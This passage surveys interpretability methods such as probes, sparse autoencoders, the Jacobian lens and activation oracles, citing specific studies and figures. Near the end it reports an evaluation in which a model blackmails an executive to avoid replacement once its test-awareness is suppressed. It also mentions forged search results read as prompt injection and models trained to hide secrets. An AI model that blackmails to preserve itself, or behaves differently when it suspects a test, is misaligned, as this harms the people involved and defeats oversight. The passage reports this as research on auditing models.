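A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested how a model learns a new task. If the model has learned to represent a sequence of moves by the board it produces, it should also use the board in the new task. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores on new inputs. One measured whether the model gave the same label to different move orders that reach the same board, and the other measured whether it treated different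 boards differently. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for same boards and 0.62 for different ones. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the model more likely to rely on the board. Instead, the trained models tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

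This fits the earlier probe results better than it might seem to. If a probe gets 99.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right on only 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77% of boards. The models in the 2025 study were also different ones and may have been weaker. (The paper puts their share of legal moves at about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' model.)

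The same study trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

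Predicting positions may not require forces, since Kepler described planetary orbits without them. Learning to predict positions may therefore not have led the model to encode forces in a form that new training could use. The 2025 results count against the idea that good predictions imply a general model of the domain, but they don't conflict with the Othello edits. Those edits show that a model uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, though it may not use that representation when it learns something else.

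### Hazards that a medical model missed

In ordinary language tasks, researchers have fewer ways to check what an activation means, and interventions often work less well. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The model's answers identified the hazard in 65 of these 144 cases (45.1%). A linear probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

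That gap is an AUC minus the share of hazards caught, which are different measures. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly and the answers 70%, a gap of 26 points. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. In the prompt, a care coordinator shared the case, but the scoring program looked for phrases addressed to the patient, such as "call your doctor". An answer that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" could therefore count as a miss. With a better scoring program, the answers caught 72.9% of the hazards.

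The probe's score may also overstate what the model had computed. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only detected whether the physician had written a case would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the lowest layer, so the words alone may account for most of its success.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses. They used four methods, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model that its developers designed around named medical concepts. For Qwen, they raised 20 directions from a sparse autoencoder. They also tried adding the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1, at two different layers. These are some of their results:

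| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: 20 hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: 20 random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard directions raised, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference vector, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference vector, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
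| Qwen: random vector, layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Without the random controls, the 17 corrections in Steerling-8B might have looked like a modest success, but switching off random concepts corrected more. The difference vector in layer 23 does seem to have a specific effect. At strength 5 it corrected 10 more cases than it lost, while the random vector lost 6 more than it corrected. There is no random control at strength 10 because the researchers ran out of computing time. The table also leaves out new false alarms among the harmless cases, which matter because a vector could correct every miss by making the model recommend urgent care for everybody.

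Basu and colleagues' results show that these methods did not reliably correct errors at the settings they tried, which is a narrower conclusion than their suggestion that steering has fundamental limits. They edited Qwen's activations at only one layer at a time, and in Othello-GPT the later layers could undo such an edit. The edits may also have been too weak. If the 3,584 numbers in an activation had a typical size of 1, the activation would have a length of about 60, and a vector of strength 1 would change it by less than 2%. The best results came at the highest strength, so a stronger edit might have done better.

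The study also provides little evidence about whether Qwen uses the information the probe found, because none of its interventions changed the activation along the probe's own direction. The difference vector separates caught hazards from missed ones and only partly matches the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases (cosine 0.50). A direct test would remove the probe's direction at several layers and count how many of the 65 detections disappear.

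### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers claim that a model carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that it uses one direction. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test this. The researcher specifies an alignment map, which links parts of the model's activations to variables in the algorithm, and then changes a variable and the activations linked to it in the same way. For addition, one variable might be the carry. Setting it to 0 in the algorithm makes 48 + 76 come out as 114, so the model should also answer 114 after the matching change to its activations. If the model and the algorithm agree across many such changes, the algorithm counts as a description of the model.

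Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. Roughly, this is because an activation usually identifies the input that produced it. A powerful enough map can recover 48 and 76 from the activation, compute the carry, and translate "set the carry to 0" into whatever activation makes the model answer 114, so the test would succeed even if the model had no representation of a carry.

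Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but the test then assumes that the model encodes information linearly, and some representations may not be linear. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much more complex the map may be in exchange for a better match. In practice, a tester can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights for comparison, and can check whether the original map still works on inputs unlike those used to fit it.

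The first Othello edits relied on a nonlinear probe, so this worry applies to them to some extent, although they also worked on boards that no game can reach. The later edits are harder to dismiss because they add the same vector for a given square whatever the rest of the board looks like. A fixed vector can't compute which moves become legal when a disc changes colour, so the model's own layers have to compute that.

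## Finding represented concepts without choosing them in advance

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label, and the interventions above have the same limit. If a model represents something nobody suspects, such as a judgement that a search result is forged, nobody will collect labels for it. Sparse autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and language models trained to describe activations produce candidate concepts without labels. They can also produce candidates that the model doesn't represent, so each one needs testing.

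### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes, like the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is the sum of a few directions out of very many. It tries to work backwards from the sum to the directions. It computes

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the activation and z is a long list of coefficients, most of which the function f sets to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a constant. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

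‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that discourages the SAE from using many directions at once. Some designs instead keep only the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

Suppose h = (4, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it exactly with coefficients of 4 and 3, which sum to 7. The single direction (0.8, 0.6) also does so, with a coefficient of 5. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients therefore favours the single direction, which is correct if the model represents one concept but not if it represents two that often occur together.

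The directions come without names, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, named them with a common automated method. For each direction, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the direction, and asked it which ones did. Its accuracy is the direction's interpretability score, and random guessing would score 0.5. The score measures how well the description predicts when the direction is active, but not whether the model uses the direction.

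### Testing SAEs on known features and against random ones

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real model represents, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four leading SAE designs, giving each the correct number of directions and sparsity.

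When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Rare concepts, which may be what an auditor is looking for, are therefore the most likely to be missing.

When all the features were made equally common, TopK's recovery rose to 99.9%, but the other three SAEs did not improve. One of these, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, so a good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right directions. The artificial features were also independent of one another, so the test did not include concepts that occur together, which are a problem for SAEs.

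For real activations, mainly from the small model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had random parts. One baseline fixed the directions at random values and another fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each direction. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let the directions move during training but kept each one's cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These are the headline results:

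| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: does one coefficient identify a property such as sentiment? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: can one fact about Paris change while others stay the same? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline accounts for most of this near match, and its directions are only partly random because training can move them a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

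The stricter baselines did worse on some tests. An SAE with fully fixed directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. But on sparse probing it reached 0.70 at one setting, the same as the trained SAE. Among 73,728 coefficients, some will track almost any property by chance. The sparse probing score is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, though the causal editing score is still some evidence.

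Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, still defends SAEs as "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed". His remarks appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited comments on the Jacobian lens. He expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

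He mainly defends SAEs as a way to generate hypotheses. An auditor investigating strange model behaviour can look at which SAE directions were active, form a suspicion and test it in another way. A dictionary with many wrong entries can still help with this, as long as the auditor doesn't treat an entry's name as a finding. The sanity checks mostly don't undermine this use, but they do show that a high interpretability score doesn't prove a model has a concept.

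### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its concepts from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The "global workspace" comes from theories of consciousness, but the experiments don't depend on them.)

An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix as though no layers remained. This works fairly well near the end of the network and poorly earlier, because the layers change how the model encodes information. The J-lens corrects for the remaining layers by estimating their average effect:

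J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over token positions and 1,000 texts to get a matrix, J. To read an activation, they multiplied it by J and then by the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

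Because of the averaging, a direction scores highly for "spider" only if it generally makes the model more likely to produce "spider", now or later. If a direction raises the word's logit in one text and lowers it in another, the effects tend to cancel out. The high-scoring words therefore name concepts that the model is in a position to mention, whether or not it is about to do so.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, shows the difference on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and as the top word from layer 22 to layer 24.

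The J-lens gives one vector per vocabulary token at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can add up to. Any activation has a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in activations. It contained recognisable concepts only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the readings were mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly predicted the next token.

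### Swapping one concept for another

A list of plausible words is weak evidence, since a reader who knows the answer will notice the words that fit. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the readings by swapping concepts. If an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 of "ant", they change the amounts to 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

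Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither animal's name was in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

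Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" vector worked only because it contained a little of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and uses it to find the number of legs.

The model can also use the same vector to answer different questions. Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Numbers had the lowest success rate, perhaps because the model's representation of a number doesn't correspond to any single token.

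The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions for the same concept might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured concept directions in another way, by averaging activations from prompts about each concept, and split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder. The table shows the percentage of swaps that worked:

| What they swapped | Reporting a chosen item, such as a sport | Two-step questions |
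|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder of the averaged direction | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

(For reports, a swap counted if the new item reached the model's five most probable answers. For two-step questions, the new answer had to come first.)

The results in the first column follow partly from the method, which picks out directions that make the model say particular words. The second column is more surprising because the J-space part made up only about 10% to 15% of the variance in the averaged directions but had more than twice the effect of the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space, most of its effect disappeared.

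### What the model can do with its J-space blocked

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the model's ten most probable next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores stayed at or near normal on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, analogies, summaries, simple ciphers and trivia questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

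Multiple-choice questions and trivia questions both test knowledge, yet only the trivia score collapsed. A model may need the J-space to produce a fact but not to recognise it among four options. Or the removal may have damaged some answers directly, since a word can be active in the middle layers before it is among the ten most probable tokens. In either case, a good multiple-choice score doesn't guarantee that the model can state the same facts without being given options.

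### Information a model uses but does not report

If only part of an activation is available for report, a model can fail to answer a question even when the activation contains the information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, such swaps almost always changed the reports and related answers but left the continuations mostly unchanged.

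The model must therefore have written using information about the language from outside the part of the J-space that the researchers changed. A tester who only asked the model to name the language would have concluded that the model had misidentified it. The researchers caused this conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in normal use.

In their other example, the difference was visible without an intervention. Claude can continue a text with short lines and break each line at about the right width, so it must keep track of the line's length. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readings while Claude was continuing the text. When the researchers asked for the length, number words appeared at many positions and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke its lines.

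A prompt can thus cause the model to put information it already has into a form it can report. This mechanism is a reason to reword a question after a failure, and to ask directly about a property instead of hoping that the model will mention it. A prompt can also introduce concepts by accident. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the readings more often than when the prompt left it out.

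Reporting a concept may depend on a small part of the network that matters little for ordinary prediction. In another test, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials. After they switched off 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers, chosen because they copy J-lens vectors between tokens, it named the concept in only 9%. Switching off these heads changed the model's most probable next token in ordinary text at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

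In both the language and the line-length examples, a direct question was enough to make the information reportable. The experiments don't establish how much of the other 90% of the variance would remain unreportable under every prompt. Some of it concerns grammar and other routine processing that testers seldom ask about. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

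### Replication and criticism of the J-lens

Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in the model compelling, though he is not convinced of every detail. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 short texts to compute the average. They reproduced the results on translation and misspelled words, but found weaker effects for reporting and for holding a concept in mind.

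Their experiments on rhyme and arithmetic in Qwen failed, although in Claude Opus 4.5 the J-lens had shown 21, 42 and 49 in turn for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Nanda thinks experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

On the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because Qwen does not always take two steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. The intermediate swap had an effect in Claude, as described earlier, which counts against this explanation for Claude, but the Qwen data provide no similar evidence against it. The evidence that J-lens vectors carry intermediate steps is therefore much better for Claude than for open models.

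Nanda is also wary of interventions on long written answers. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" at positions early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. But the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test also fell, from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that removing the vectors may simply have stopped the model from writing those words, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of removing an unwritten suspicion that the scenario was a test.

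Nanda is more impressed by a case in which an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 forged search results. The model ignored them without comment in its reply, while the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation himself. He expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting such hypotheses but less good at confirming them, and to produce many false alarms.

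The Qwen experiments also revealed a concept that nobody was looking for. Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens readings after ambiguous sentences, including poetry, puns and crossword clues. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for these tokens, Qwen more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. But only removing the vectors had little effect, and the stronger subtraction may have damaged the model in other ways, so Nanda treats the finding as preliminary.

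Chinese has single tokens for some ideas that take several in English, which may be why the concept was visible in Qwen. The J-lens cannot name a concept that has no token of its own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. It also doesn't show how the model relates the concepts it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". SAE directions don't have to correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that the best ones match the directions the model itself uses more closely than J-lens vectors do. In some of the layers where the J-space begins, the next layer amplified the SAE directions most aligned with the J-space even more than it amplified the J-lens vectors.

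### Models that describe activations in words

Another approach is to train a language model to read activations and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such readers from fine-tuned copies of the models they wanted to study. The user writes a prompt with some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the program adds an activation from the studied model to the oracle's own activation in an early layer:

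h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation and v is the activation it reads. The formula scales v to the length of h so that the oracle can handle activations from different layers.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions given to the studied model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required giving the words just before or after the activations. The user can ask an open question, so nobody has to collect labels for a new concept.

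An oracle is a whole language model, though, so a right answer may come from its own reasoning. It has been trained to recover nearby words from activations, so it could partly reconstruct a film review and then judge the sentiment itself. Overly powerful probes have the same problem, but less severely. A fairer test is to ask the oracle about something that the studied model learned in training and that is absent from the studied model's prompt.

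Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined activations. On another task, finding a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle made these gains without having trained on activations from models with secrets. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did worse than a text-only method that had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".

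Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic described in 2026, can describe an activation without being asked a question about it. One model turns the activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training improves the reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. As with SAEs, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The two models could come to use a phrase as a code for a pattern that has little to do with its ordinary meaning, or the description could contain false details that the second model ignores.

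### Blind spots and invented answers

It seems natural to train an oracle on the very model it will audit. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words, then trained oracles on activations from these versions or from the original model. For models trained only on the secret-word game and willing to give hints, the oracles had these success rates, in per cent:

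| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| Models hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| Models hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

The oracle with the most exposure to a secret word was the least likely to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva found that a probe could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, and they traced the failure to the oracle's middle and later layers, which turn information into an answer. One plausible reason is that the word left a trace in every training example, so the oracle may have learned to ignore that trace because it didn't help distinguish one example from another. When the models concealed the word more strictly, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

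(The 94% is much higher than the 21% in the earlier study partly because these secrets were probably easier to read. The earlier models trained mostly on ordinary conversations, which weakens the trace of a secret, and the two studies used different models and prompts.)

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, especially if the concept was always present during the oracle's training. Its positive answers also need checking. All three of Karvonen and colleagues' training tasks call for a definite answer, so they give an oracle little practice at replying that the activations don't contain what the user asked about. There is no reason to expect an oracle trained this way to be well calibrated, meaning right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answers a probability of 80%. Its accuracy at naming secret words was 21%, so nearly four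 in five of the words it named were wrong, and a real auditor would not know which.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that oracles and natural language autoencoders may both produce content that has no basis in the activations. Nanda isn't confident enough in the autoencoders to treat their descriptions as ground truth when testing other methods. He counts agreement between the autoencoders and the J-lens as some support for both, but the two methods are not fully independent because both rely on how the model represents words.

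A tester can measure how often an oracle invents answers by asking the same question about activations that cannot contain the answer, such as those of the model before it learned the secret. If the oracle names "moon" for those too, its answer is not evidence about the secret. The tester can also check the probabilities the oracle assigns to words it didn't write. In Bersia and Gaintseva's harder tests, the right word was often more probable than chance would predict even when the oracle wrote a different one.

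## Comparing what is encoded with what the model says

When a probe finds a property that the model's answers don't show, the information must get lost somewhere between the activations and the reply. The remedy depends on where. A better prompt or a different cut-off between two answers may be enough, or the tester may need access to the model's internals.

### Three measurements of the same cases

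A tester can find the place by measuring the same cases at three points:

1. Write questions with exact right answers that the model can answer with one of two tokens, such as YES and NO. Use equal numbers of each.
2. Let the model answer, and calculate the accuracy of the text.
3. Record the margin for each question, meaning the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, and calculate its AUC.
4. Train a linear probe on activations from some groups of questions, and calculate its AUC on the other groups.

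The probe needs the usual controls, above all a classifier that sees only the text.

These measurements follow the order of the model's own calculation. At the last layer, the margin is

m = u·h

where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the output matrix's weights for YES and for NO. If the sampling program picks the likelier of the two tokens, the answer is YES whenever m is above zero. The margin thus reduces a long list of numbers to one, and the answer keeps only its sign. Each step can lose information about the right answer but cannot add any. If the probe does much better than the margin, the loss happens before or at the output matrix. If the margin does much better than the answers, the cut-off is in the wrong place.

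### Asking about a sentence instead of scoring it

Hu and Levy compared two kinds of output, without a probe, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They measured the probabilities that six models gave to words and sentences, then asked the models about the same words and sentences:

| Ability | Direct measurement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | What is the best next word? |
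| Choose the plausible word | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of the two is more likely to come next? |
| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence of English? |
| Compare two sentences | The same | Which is the better English sentence? |

Direct measurement mostly did better than prompting on the first two tasks, as it had on grammar. The two methods' item-by-item results agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

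Hu and Levy also used probabilities to score the questions, for example by checking whether "Yes" was more likely than "No". Sampling therefore did not cause the models' worse performance on the questions.

The cut-off may still explain part of the loss when models judged one sentence at a time. The direct method only requires the model to rank the two sentences correctly, but the question requires it to place each one on the right side of a fixed line between "Yes" and "No". A model that answered "Yes" every time would score 50%, even if it always gave "Yes" a higher probability for the better sentence. Every model that scored above chance did become more accurate when the question presented both sentences together.

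Testers of commercial models often cannot make this comparison because they lack access to the token probabilities it requires. For example, OpenAI stopped giving users the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *LLMs Know More than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in models' answers. They reported that a model may encode the right answer yet consistently generate a wrong one. However, probes trained on one dataset failed on others, so they had not found a universal signal of truth.

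An error detector may also pick up only the model's uncertainty, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out. A model could encode doubt about "Lyon" as the capital of France without encoding "Paris". They therefore defined knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers to one question:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

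K resembles an AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a score can't raise K just by separating easy questions from hard ones. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

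| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

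The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, although it gives neither a probability above 0.5. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 would therefore reject every answer in the table. K does not depend on a cut-off, so shifting every answer's score by the same amount cannot produce a gap in K.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. For the 64% of questions where the samples did not include the reference answer, they added it by hand. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. This kept the probe from simply learning which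 questions the model could answer.

The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%. The best external score was always the probability the model assigned to a proposed answer being correct. The models could therefore recognise some correct answers that they were unlikely to write.

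For 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 tries, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate. The probe was much less useful for choosing among answers the model had written. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, the most probable of the sampled answers 22.3%, and the one the probe ranked highest 23.7%. If the samples had always included the right answer, the probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time.

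Some of the probe's success may come from the form of the answers. Its correct examples were the model's most probable answers, while its wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odd text. The probe may therefore have learned to give higher scores to clean, ordinary names, and the answers added by hand came from a database of such names. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier given only the text.

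### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made all three measurements on a set of logic questions in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Each question gave premises and a conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. The questions used 30 patterns of argument, each with 20 different subjects. Each of the 600 valid conclusions had an invalid version with a single change in meaning. Most changes reversed a statement, while others swapped parts of it, such as which of two items built successfully and which passed its tests.

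The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so got exactly half of them right. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions. Reversing the order of the two options in the prompt changed nothing. The table compares it with two larger models of the same family:

| Measurement | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
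| Accuracy, taking the likelier of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For each test, Villuri and colleagues trained the probe and chose its layer using 29 of the 30 argument patterns, then tested the probe on the remaining one. The smallest model's answers contain no information about which conclusions are valid, but its margins rank the conclusions by validity well, and the probe on its activations ranks them even better.

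The largest model gave less accurate written answers than the mid-sized one because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Of its remaining replies, 93.7% were correct.

A high AUC on this task can come from plausibility rather than logic, because some invalid conclusions are implausible by themselves. A text-only classifier based on the overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817. On invalid conclusions that swapped who did what, the probe reached only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. The model therefore uses the premises, but a good part of the 0.964 reflects plausibility. The same may be true of the margin's 0.887, which Villuri and colleagues did not break down in this way.

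### The misplaced cut-off

All of the smallest model's margins were above zero. Their mean was 4.6 times their standard deviation, and this ratio is what Villuri and colleagues call the offset. Four invented margins have about the same offset, with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Does the conclusion follow? | Margin | Answer, cut-off at 0 | Answer, cut-off at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
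| Yes | 6.0 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| No | 4.0 | YES | NO |
| No | 3.4 | YES | NO |

The ranking is perfect, so moving the cut-off to 4.5 makes all four answers right without changing the model. If margins followed a normal distribution with an offset of 4.6, only about two in a million would fall below zero, so 1,200 YES answers in a row are to be expected.

Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off on 29 of 30 patterns of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this with each pattern left out in turn. Changing this one number raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

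It could hardly have done better, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their centres lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

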